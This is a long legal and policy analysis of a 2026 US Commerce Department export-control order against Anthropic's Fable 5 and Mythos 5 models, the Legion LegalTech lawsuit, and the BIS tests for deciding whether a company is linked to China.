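Mythos 5 thus came back before Fable 5, which remained under the full requirement, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the technology. A listed US infrastructure company could use Mythos 5 because the government trusted it, but Fable 5 was for the public, so its safety depended on the safeguards that were in doubt.

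No published account says that Anthropic applied for or received a license, although the first letter had set out that route. Commerce instead changed the requirement.

### The withdrawal on June 30

Lutnick's third letter, dated June 30, ended the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on July 1.

Before this, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

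Lutnick based the withdrawal on three commitments by Anthropic, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists them. The company would look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be asked, help the government set standards for releasing its present and later models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement is more specific. It undertook to:

- give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests;
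- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share its reports on threats before publishing them;
- set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing;
- work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this continues work that Anthropic was already doing. The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The bypass in Amazon's report would presumably score low on the first measure because, by Anthropic's assessment, weaker models could do the same things.

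Commerce kept the right to bring the requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are undisclosed, so an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic had broken one.

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is odd because an executive order a month earlier had disclaimed any requirement for government approval.

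### Other developers

No similar letter to another AI developer appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest case is OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during a preview phase, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. The government cleared a broad launch in early July, after further testing by CAISI, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

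Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. Legally, the two cases did differ, because OpenAI faced no known license requirement and no penalties for refusing. But the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline, and Altman told his staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) also questions how voluntary such reviews are after the Anthropic order. Kessler told Congress in July that developers that ignore the process in the executive order are now aware that the agency has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

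Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had asked Lutnick on June 18 whether Commerce had sent, or planned to send, equivalent letters to other developers. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), requested an answer by June 26, but no reply appears to be public. "Is informed” letters are confidential, so Commerce may have sent others that have not been reported. A letter that forced a widely used model offline would be hard to hide, but one that concerned an unreleased model, or a few customers of an existing one, could easily stay private.

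## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

When a customer in Seoul types a question into Claude Fable 5 and reads the answer, the model never leaves Anthropic's computers. The Commerce Department still treated this as an export in its June 12 letter. No court has decided whether that was right, and most of the lawyers who have published analyses of the order doubt it. They have much less doubt that giving a foreigner the weights is an export. Answers that contain sensitive technical information are the hardest to classify.

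The order was lawful only if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were items that the EAR cover, and if letting people use them counted as exporting or releasing them. The law also had to allow a license requirement for every foreigner in the world.

### The two provisions in the letter

One of the provisions Lutnick relied on, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports to the military-intelligence services of specified countries. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, so it did not matter that the models were not on the Commerce Control List.

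The order, by contrast, covered exports "to any destination worldwide", according to the text News Times carried. It applied even to the UK government's AI Security Institute, which lost access while evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The government's best answer is that § 744.22 also covers diversion. A harmless buyer can pass an item on to a Chinese intelligence service, and access to an online model is especially easy to share. A user in Toronto could give a password to somebody in Beijing or forward questions for them, and Anthropic might not notice. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk. Lutnick used the same reasoning on June 26, when he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" before easing the requirement,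 as Axios reported.

But people can pass on access to almost any online service. If that alone justifies a worldwide requirement, the list of countries in § 744.22 hardly limits anything. For example, under the deemed export rule, a release to a Canadian in Boston is an export to Canada. BIS would need some reason to think that this Canadian might pass the model to a listed country's intelligence service, and there is none in the published parts of the letter.

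Lutnick's other authority, the interim controls provision in 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), fits a worldwide order better because it is not limited to military intelligence, but it poses a procedural difficulty. In Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in § 4817(b)(2)(B), which they read as required before the department identifies a technology to control.

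The government can reply that interim controls exist for cases too urgent for a long public process. Kessler told Congress that the order did not need an interagency review, but according to S&P Global, he was describing how "is informed" letters work in general. He may be right about § 744.22, but that would not settle the question about § 4817. Commerce seems to have relied on § 744.22 to issue the order quickly and on § 4817 to make it broad, and no court has ruled on whether it may combine them.

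Even if it may, the government would still have to show that using a model is an export, reexport or transfer, since both provisions concern those activities.

### What Anthropic was supposedly exporting

Lutnick named the models as the controlled items, not their weights or source code. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before named a model itself as a controlled item. Even the AI Diffusion Rule put only weights on the control list.

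The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, and Mayer Brown assumes that Commerce was treating the models as technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a machine or a program. If Fable 5 is controlled technology, there should be another item that it is needed to develop, produce or use, but Lutnick did not name one. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word's inclusion back to at least 1996, long before systems like Claude existed.

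According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter required a license for sending a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, or releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Someone who copies the weights could do any of these, but it is not obvious that someone who asks Fable 5 a question over the internet does.

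Hoefer asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model or the capability. Commerce appears to have meant the capability. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that under this reading, letting a foreigner use a model is comparable to teaching that person controlled technical knowledge.

### Whether an answer releases the model

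For users inside the United States, using a model over the internet is a deemed export under § 734.13 only if it involves a release of technology or source code. Unlike someone who receives a model's weights and so has the whole model, a user who sends a prompt gets text back and, as a Harvard Law Review essay points out, never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release.

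BIS has made statements that support this view. It explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it. It also said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Similarly, a person can use Fable 5 all day without learning how Anthropic made it.

BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June, and companies had relied on them for years. Export control experts told Reuters the same thing after the order.

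The government could argue that BIS wrote those opinions long before anyone could pay for online access to an AI model that is good at hacking, and that an agency may change its interpretation when technology changes. That is a good argument for creating a control but a weaker argument that BIS already has one, because the danger of a service does not make it a transfer of technology. BIS could also defend such a large change more easily if it had explained it in a public rule.

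The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would settle the matter by amending ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, as does the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

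The exclusion of object code from the deemed export rule also counts against Commerce. Giving object code to a foreign colleague in Texas is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct readable source code from it with a lot of work. The colleague receives a complete working program, while a remote user of Fable 5 receives no part of the program, so it would be odd for the law to treat the remote user more strictly. However, the exclusion applies only inside the United States, and sending the same object code to Seoul would be an export.

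### The exception for published software

Anthropic might also have relied on § 734.7, which excludes published software from the EAR. Harvard Law Review calls this exception "a plausible out" because it covers widely disseminated software and Fable 5 had an enormous number of users.

The government would have trouble arguing that Fable 5 was unpublished on the grounds that the public could use it but could not obtain a copy. If letting people use a model counts as giving it to them, Anthropic had already given Fable 5 to the general public, which looks a lot like publishing it. If it does not count, there was no export. This argument does not help with Mythos 5, which only a small number of Glasswing partners had.

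### Distillation as a kind of transfer

Commerce could reply that a rival who asks a model enough questions can use the answers to train a new model, a process called distillation. If the new model can do much of what the original could, the rival has obtained something valuable without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has itself complained about distillation, so it would find it hard to deny the risk.

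This argument is strongest when a customer sends a huge number of carefully chosen prompts. It is a poor reason to treat a single question as a release, because nobody can rebuild a model from one answer. An essay in the Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which is also possible but slow and inefficient. The EAR do not treat a release of object code as a release of the source code, so the essay argues that there is no reason to treat a model's answers as a release of the model.

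The comparison would weaken if distillation proved much easier than reverse engineering. Even then, Commerce would have to overcome BIS's own statement about potential access, because most users never try to distill anything.

### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein raises the argument that a model's answer could be an export even if the model itself stays where it is. The EAR already cover some equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes out information that someone needs to develop or use such a tool, the answer might itself be controlled technology. Sending it to Seoul would then be an export, just as if an Anthropic employee had written and emailed it.

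This is probably the government's best theory, but it covers very little of what people do with a model. A recipe, for example, is not technology for a controlled item. An answer that only repeats published information is also outside the EAR, which could matter a great deal here because Anthropic said the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were already known. The exact wording of the definition matters too. Rozenshtein quotes the EAR as covering information "necessary" for an item, but Mayer Brown says the statute uses "necessary" and the EAR use "required".

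A Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick did not base the order on this theory. He imposed the requirement on the two models and did not mention individual answers or the controlled items they might help somebody build. The essay adds that an answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, so a ban on using the model at most bans potential access to controlled technology.

Rozenshtein does not claim that the theory automatically justifies a ban on all foreign use. Commerce would have to defend such a ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The dispute over Amazon's bypass would therefore have some legal importance. A total ban would be hard to justify if the safeguards worked, because foreigners would receive few controlled answers. If the safeguards did not work, Commerce could argue that it could not stop the dangerous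 answers without stopping the rest.

The theory would also create problems for companies that never received a letter. If an answer can be an export of technology on the control list, any AI provider whose model gives such an answer to a foreigner may already need a license. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading of the order could affect any company that sells AI services to foreign customers or has foreign employees who maintain its AI systems. It also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was trying to address the offensive material these models could produce and was not claiming authority over AI models generally.

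### Three cases

Suppose Anthropic employs a South Korean engineer in California on a temporary work visa, whose job includes copying model weights between servers. This is the easiest case for the government. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review says access to them is probably a release. The ability to copy them might by itself count only as potential access, but Anthropic also gave the engineer a password knowing the engineer would use it to open the files, and the EAR can treat that like sharing the technology.

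The engineer's one remaining argument is that weights resemble object code more than source code, because they are numbers that a computer processes and no person can read. Object code is exempt from the deemed export rule. The argument would not help if the engineer flew to Seoul with the weights on a drive, because that would be an actual export rather than a deemed one.

Suppose the same engineer goes home and asks Fable 5 to fix a bug in a personal project. The engineer gets an answer but learns nothing about the weights, so there is probably no deemed export unless the answer contains controlled technology. Lutnick's letter still covered this use as fully as it covered copying the weights. Rozenshtein points out that even a control on weights alone could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

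If a customer in Seoul sends the same prompt, the deemed export rule does not apply, because the customer is abroad. The issue is whether the answer Anthropic sends back includes anything controlled. If the answer is a corrected spreadsheet formula, it is hard to see what the controlled item would be. If it is a complete working program of a kind that the EAR control, Anthropic may have exported software, and the exemption for object code would not apply.

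In all three cases the destination is South Korea, which is not listed in § 744.22. Commerce would therefore have to make a convincing argument about diversion or rely on § 4817, even for the engineer with the weights.

### Other legal routes

The Treasury has clearer power over services than Commerce does. Many of its sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate a range of transactions, including dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) already restricts certain cloud-based services under its Russia sanctions. If OFAC barred Anthropic from serving a named Russian company, the ban would apply whether or not that company had received the model.

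A ban on every foreign user would be harder to defend under IEEPA, because the Berman Amendment stops the President from using the act to control "informational materials". Fable 5's answers arguably qualify. The government could respond that OFAC's exemption covers materials that already exist, whereas Fable 5 generates each answer on request. ECRA has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment, although the EAR's exclusion for published material provides some of the same protection.

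OFAC also has nothing like an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review considers another possible authority, Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information and communications technology. But that order was about imports and has agencies determine which countries or persons are adversaries, so it would be an awkward basis for denying Canadians access to an American product.

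The Treasury's rules on cloud services were issued under a different statute from the EAR, and OFAC's reading of "transaction" under IEEPA does not determine how a court should interpret "release" in the EAR. Commerce might still cite the Treasury's rules to show that the government has long regulated cloud services.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could work out which technical features of a model concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List. Every developer would then know which models were controlled, but this would not settle whether using a listed model over the internet is an export.

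### The Legion lawsuit

On June 23, while the models were still offline, an Anthropic customer called Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington over its loss of access. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, but some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion said that AI was advancing so quickly that the company could never recover the ground it lost while Fable 5 was unavailable.

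Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement during the case. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes the complaint as arguing that Commerce had gone beyond ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Anthropic was not a party. When asked about the case, it referred The Next Web to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with the company.

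Legion was in a better position to sue than most American customers because Commerce had directly barred its Canadian developers from using Fable 5, but its American staff lost the model because Anthropic chose to turn it off for everyone. Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act was weaker, because ECRA exempts most Commerce actions under it from that act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Legion would probably have had to convince the judge that Commerce had acted outside ECRA, and its best argument was that using a model is not an export. The argument about informational materials was also weak, because Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA.

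The case ended without a ruling on any of this. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access abroad, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce had already withdrawn the order, so the court had nothing left to cancel. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, also published the critical analysis of Lutnick's June 30 letter.

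Commerce withdrew the order without giving up its legal theory. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of approved organizations, which would have been unnecessary if their use of Mythos 5 had never required a license. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote on June 30 that a license was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports. This wording implies that a license had been required until then.

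### Questions from Congress

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked twelve questions. They asked for every legal authority Commerce was relying on, the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk, and the technical evaluations behind it. They asked whether other models, including ones with published weights, had the same abilities and remained unrestricted. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, what it would take to lift the order, and who would decide. The members offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

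The members did not directly ask in any of their twelve questions whether using a model is an export. They came closest when they asked Commerce to identify its authorities, and a full reply would presumably have had to explain the theory.

Commerce does not appear to have answered publicly. Kessler addressed some of the same issues in his July testimony and said he expected the government to write more rules on releases of advanced models. According to S&P Global's account, he did not explain why sending a model a prompt and receiving an answer amounts to an export. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

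On July 31 the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, published a report on the government's disputes with Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the report set out several steps Congress could take in response. MeriTalk describes the government's authority to restrict AI providers as one of the questions the disputes have raised.

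## How officials decide that a company is linked to China

US export law has no general definition of a company linked to China. Instead, it has several tests, written at different times for different purposes, and a company can fail one while passing all the others. Most use fixed criteria, such as a name on a list, a percentage of shares or the location of a headquarters, but one requires officials to judge how likely an item is to reach someone who should not have it. All the tests set conditions on exports, so they would affect the users of an AI model only if using the model counts as an export, which is disputed.

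### The Entity List

This is the easiest test for an exporter, because the list is public. Deciding which companies to list is harder, because BIS needs "specific and articulable facts" to support its belief that a company is a threat. The regulation's examples of harmful conduct include supporting terrorists, supplying parts for conventional weapons, and obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials verify that a buyer is using an item as promised.

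A listing is therefore a judgment about conduct, not nationality. Most Chinese companies are not on the list, and a South Korean company could be. A company can even be listed through no fault of its own, for example because its government keeps refusing to cooperate with end-use checks.

The interagency committee can add a company to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list even if all the others want to remove it.

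The list's main weakness is that each entry covers one company. Before the Affiliates Rule, BIS applied an entry to a company's branches in the same country, but not to "legally distinct" companies that it owned. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia could buy goods unless BIS had listed the office too or the exporter had information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company. A listed company could also create a new subsidiary and buy through it. BIS complained that it frequently had to publish new entries to catch such subsidiaries.

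BIS has one way to deal with companies changing their names. If several listed companies share an address, or BIS does not know who operates there, it can list the address alone. Every company using that address then needs a license.

### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on September 29, 2025, effective immediately. It extended the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they own at least 50 percent. BIS borrowed the threshold from OFAC, which had used it in sanctions for years, so many exporters already knew how to apply it. The rule covers owners on the Entity List, owners on the Military End-User List (a separate BIS list of foreign military buyers), and owners under certain Treasury sanctions.

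When BIS adopted the 50% rule, Kessler said the agency was "closing the loopholes" (Davis Polk, *BIS adopts 50% rule*, 2025). The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rule would come back automatically unless BIS took further action.

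A few days before the year was up, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to January 10, 2027. BIS did not explain why it chose a two-month extension. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce. BIS does not appear to have published any later change by early December 2026, so the rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again or replaces the rule. A replacement could differ from the original, because BIS says it has not yet considered the public comments on the original.

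BIS estimated that the rule and its related changes would add only 245 license applications a year. The rule would probably affect more customers than that, since many exporters would turn away restricted customers rather than apply for a license.

### How the rule counts ownership

BIS adds together the shares of a firm that listed companies own, and the firm is subject to the restrictions if the total is 50 percent or more. In BIS's own example, holdings of 35 and 15 percent are enough. The owners can be unrelated and on different lists. If their entries carry different requirements, the firm is subject to the stricter ones, even when those apply to the smaller shareholder.

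Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of Company B, and Company B owns 50 percent of Company C. Company B is restricted because its listed owner holds more than half of it. BIS then treats Company B like a listed owner, so Company B's 50 percent stake makes Company C restricted too. BIS does not multiply the percentages along the chain. If it did, the listed company's share of Company C would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, and Company C would not be restricted.

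Davis Polk, a law firm, calls this the "light switch" principle, because each company in the chain is either fully restricted or not restricted at all. The principle can also leave a company unrestricted when a listed company holds most of the economic interest in it. In one of the firm's examples, a listed company owns 49 percent of Company B and 40 percent of Company C, and Company B owns the other 60 percent of Company C. The listed company's stake in Company B is just under the threshold, so Company B's stake in Company C does not count. The listed company's direct 40 percent stake is too small to restrict Company C, even though its total economic interest is 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.4, or about 69 percent. OFAC has confirmed this result for its own rule. BIS has not addressed it explicitly, but Davis Polk expects the agency to follow OFAC.

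| Ownership of the final company | Listed parties' economic interest | Restricted under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed parties hold 30% and 25% | 55% | Yes |
| A listed party owns 60% of a company that holds 50% | 30% | Yes |
| A listed party holds 40%, and owns 49% of a company that holds the other 60% | About 69% | Probably not |

The rule also does not take control into account. A listed company could own 45 percent of a firm and choose most of its directors without triggering the rule. US companies are exempt, whoever owns them. The rule applies only if the owner is on a list, so it does not cover a firm owned entirely by unlisted Chinese investors.

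### When an exporter cannot establish ownership

Company ownership is often hard to trace, especially where shares are privately held or the country keeps poor public records. BIS addressed this in the Affiliates Rule with a new warning sign called Red Flag 29. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of its customer must find out how much. If it cannot, it needs a license to proceed, unless one of the few license exceptions applies.

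In the application, the exporter has to name the listed owners, describe how it tried to find out how much of the customer they own, and explain why it failed. BIS meanwhile treats the customer as subject to the strictest requirements that apply to its listed owners. If BIS finds that listed parties own less than half of the customer, it returns the application because no license is necessary.

Liability is strict, which means that BIS can penalize an exporter for an unlicensed sale even if the exporter had no reason to suspect that the buyer had a listed owner, although ignorance may reduce the penalty. Checking the government's combined list of restricted names would no longer be enough, because most affiliates would not be on it.

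ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points to two gaps in this guidance. BIS has not explained how much checking it expects when nothing about a customer looks wrong, or how it would decide an application if it could not establish the ownership itself. A multinational could pay a data company to trace its customers' owners, but a small exporter might have to rely on an internet search.

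The suspension removed these duties along with the rest of the rule. Exporters still may not sell to a company that they know, or have reason to know, is acting as a front for a listed party, regardless of who owns its shares.

### Headquarters

BIS used a much broader test in its November 2026 rule on rented chips. A customer meets the test if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, a group that includes China. Morrison Foerster explains that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. A customer does not need to have a listed owner or to have done anything wrong, so the test covers an ordinary Chinese retailer and its subsidiary in Singapore.

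A data center operator can easily apply this test to a famous company. The test is harder to apply to a startup with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, a chief executive in Singapore and most of its engineers in Shenzhen, because its official headquarters may reveal little about where people make the decisions. The operator also has to trace the customer's ownership to its ultimate owner, which can be as difficult as counting shares under the Affiliates Rule.

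The test does not cover a company outside China that has large Chinese investors but no Chinese parent. A founder who wants to rent chips may also be able to move the company's headquarters abroad. BIS has no equivalent test for the users of AI models.

### Military-intelligence end users

Lutnick relied partly on the military-intelligence rule when he ordered Anthropic to restrict its models. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of a country's armed services or national guard. An exporter needs a license if it knows that an item is intended, even partly, for one of these organizations from China or another listed country. BIS reviews license applications under this rule with a presumption of denial.

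BIS names one Chinese organization, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. For organizations located in China, this is only an example, and other military-intelligence bodies also meet the definition. In countries the rule does not cover, such as South Korea, only organizations that BIS has named meet it, so an unnamed Chinese military-intelligence unit in Seoul would not.

China's civilian intelligence services do not meet this definition, though BIS has separate restrictions for other government intelligence organizations. A commercial company does not meet it merely by having links to the Chinese military. The exporter would need to know that the company was going to pass the item on, which the company would be unlikely to disclose.

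### Citizenship and permanent residency

The deemed export rule classifies individuals in the United States by their "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", as quoted in Harvard Law Review. An engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. So does a Chinese citizen whose most recent permanent residency is in Canada. A Chinese citizen with a US green card is not a foreign person under this rule.

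An employer can check a person's nationality from a passport and immigration papers, but nationality is a poor guide to whether someone will pass information to the Chinese government. Under a nationality test, a Chinese dissident counts as a link to China, while a Canadian secretly working for a Chinese company does not.

It also applies to people rather than companies, so an American firm does not become Chinese by hiring a Chinese engineer.

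### A finding of diversion risk

BIS can also restrict a company that passes all the fixed tests. Under § 744.11, the section that governs much of the Entity List, it can tell an exporter that a license is necessary for:

- a particular transaction, because there is an unacceptable risk that somebody intends it as a way around an Entity List entry;
- sales to a particular company, because there is an unacceptable risk that the company is an agent, front or shell for a listed party, or is otherwise helping it to avoid the restrictions;
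- sales to a particular company that BIS has the same grounds to restrict as it would need for an Entity List entry.

The military-intelligence section contains a similar power, which Lutnick used for the June 12 order.

None of these powers has an ownership threshold. A front company may have no listed shareholder, and its owner on paper may be a relative of the person who controls it. Officials can instead consider shipping records, the managers' backgrounds, past purchases and secret intelligence. BIS needs "specific and articulable facts" to restrict a company on Entity List grounds, but the other provisions refer only to an unacceptable risk, which neither section defines.

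BIS sends the notice to the exporter, not to the company it is worried about. It can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. The notice has to describe the license requirement and how BIS will review applications, but § 744.11 does not require BIS to include the facts behind its decision.

### SK Telecom under each test

The public facts about SK Telecom do not meet any of the fixed tests for a company.

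| Test | What is publicly known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | No account reports a listing | Not met |
| 50 percent ownership by listed parties | No known listed owner, and the rule is on hold | Not met |
| Headquarters | The carrier and its parent group are based in South Korea | Not met |
| Military-intelligence end user | The carrier is not among the named organizations | Not met |
| Citizenship or permanent residency | Applies only to individual employees | Does not apply to the company |
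| Diversion risk | No published finding, and officials' evidence is unknown | Possible |

SK Telecom's remaining investment in UNISK, its joint venture with China Unicom, does not bring SK Telecom under the Affiliates Rule, because the rule covers companies that listed parties own, and here SK Telecom is the owner. Even if China Unicom were on the Entity List and owned half of UNISK, the restrictions would extend to UNISK but not to SK Telecom. For the rule to cover SK Telecom, a listed party would have to own a large part of it, which would be hard to hide because SK Telecom files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

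An individual employee's citizenship could matter. If Anthropic showed controlled technology to a Korean engineer from SK Telecom in San Francisco, that would be a deemed export to South Korea. If the engineer were a Chinese citizen with no permanent residency elsewhere, it would be a deemed export to China. The result would be the same if the engineer worked for an American bank, because it doesn't depend on the employer.

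The remaining test is diversion risk. The tiny business in China that Tom's Hardware documented and the UNISK investment would be weak evidence that SK Telecom was likely to pass Mythos to a Chinese intelligence service. The officials may have had other information, applied a lower standard than BIS would need for an Entity List entry, or applied none of these tests. The last is possible because the White House reportedly made a request, and no known legal document names the carrier.

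### Links that the fixed tests miss

The fixed company tests trace ownership only downward, from a listed party or a Chinese parent to the companies it currently owns. Many commercial relationships with China do not fit that pattern, though a security official might reasonably care about some of them.

Minority stakes are the hardest cases to classify. BIS treats a significant minority holding by a listed party, or overlapping board members, as a red flag that calls for further checks. An investor with a 30 percent stake may be able to appoint a director, see confidential plans or threaten to sell. The Chinese side has less influence when a foreign company holds a stake in a Chinese one, as SK Telecom once did in China Unicom.

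Any influence such a holding creates should mostly disappear when the investor sells. SK Telecom's old investment could therefore matter now only through lasting ties, such as personal relationships or technical cooperation. Past conduct, however, can still count against a company, because BIS can list one that "has been involved" in harmful activities even if it has since stopped.

If a listed Chinese company and a Korean company each owned half of a joint venture, the Affiliates Rule would restrict the venture but not the Korean partner. When BIS issued the rule, it let exporters keep dealing without a license for about 60 days with many joint ventures involving American or allied companies. BIS seems to have thought that cutting these ventures off abruptly would be too disruptive. But the two partners' staff may share offices, software and technical knowledge, which would interest an official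 worried about diversion.

If BIS listed one subsidiary of a conglomerate, the rule would not cover its sister companies unless listed parties owned at least half of them. Officials assessing SK Telecom could still consider the rest of SK Group, since Beijing could in theory pressure the whole group by threatening SK hynix's factory in China.

A supplier can have ties to a company without owning any part of it. Huawei is on the Entity List, but the listing restricts sales to Huawei, not purchases from it, so LG Uplus can use Huawei's network equipment without meeting any fixed test for links to China. Yet a supplier that installs or maintains a carrier's equipment could be a more direct security risk than a small shareholder, because its engineers may have access to the network.

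### The case for discretion

A fixed ownership threshold helps honest companies tell whether a rule covers them, but it also shows dishonest ones how to evade it. A listed party can keep its stake at 49 percent, hold it through another company, or transfer its shares to a friend. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, found in UK corporate records that one owner gave up a firm two days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, leaving two associates with equal shares. The rule may not have been the reason, since the owner had been transferring other firms to one of the associates since 2022, but the case shows how quickly ownership on paper can change.

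In the Affiliates Rule, BIS kept the power to list companies in which listed parties own less than 50 percent, and it asked for comments on whether that threshold was too high. A lower threshold would catch more evasion, but it would also cover more harmless companies, and listed parties could still arrange their holdings to stay below it.

The need to act on secret intelligence is an even stronger argument for giving officials discretion. They might learn from an informant that an engineer at a foreign carrier reports to a Chinese agency. The carrier's ownership records would not show this, and publishing the information could expose the informant. If the engineer had access to a model that finds software flaws, the agency might use the model while officials waited for evidence they could make public.

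Officials can also use their discretion to make the rules less harsh. The committee can exempt a harmless affiliate from the Affiliates Rule, and BIS can restrict one product for one customer without putting the customer on the Entity List. Fixed rules, by contrast, apply even where officials have no particular concern. BIS has confirmed, for example, that the Affiliates Rule makes no exception for hospitals.

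### The case against discretion

SK Telecom has denied having ties to China, but officials have not told the company which ties they had in mind, so it cannot show that they are mistaken or offer to end the ties. Without this information, other foreign companies also struggle to judge which Chinese suppliers, investors or partners might make them lose access to American AI.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials are treating similar companies alike. The White House reportedly objected to SK Telecom but not, as far as anyone has reported, to SK hynix, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the reason was a good one, a mistake, a rumor or a political grudge. Just Security made a similar complaint about the June 12 order, arguing that private directives leave industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat.

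A listed company can ask the committee to remove it and receive a written decision. Under the Affiliates Rule, a majority-owned company could ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's entry. A company named in a private notice to an exporter may not know about the notice, and § 744.11 provides no procedure for the company to contest it. SK Telecom has even less recourse because there is no known notice to contest.

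Politics can still influence fixed rules. BIS described the Affiliates Rule as necessary for national security and then suspended it in a trade deal. Because it did so in a published regulation, companies and members of Congress could see what had happened and object. If an official dropped a private request as part of a trade negotiation, or made one to gain an advantage, it might never become known.

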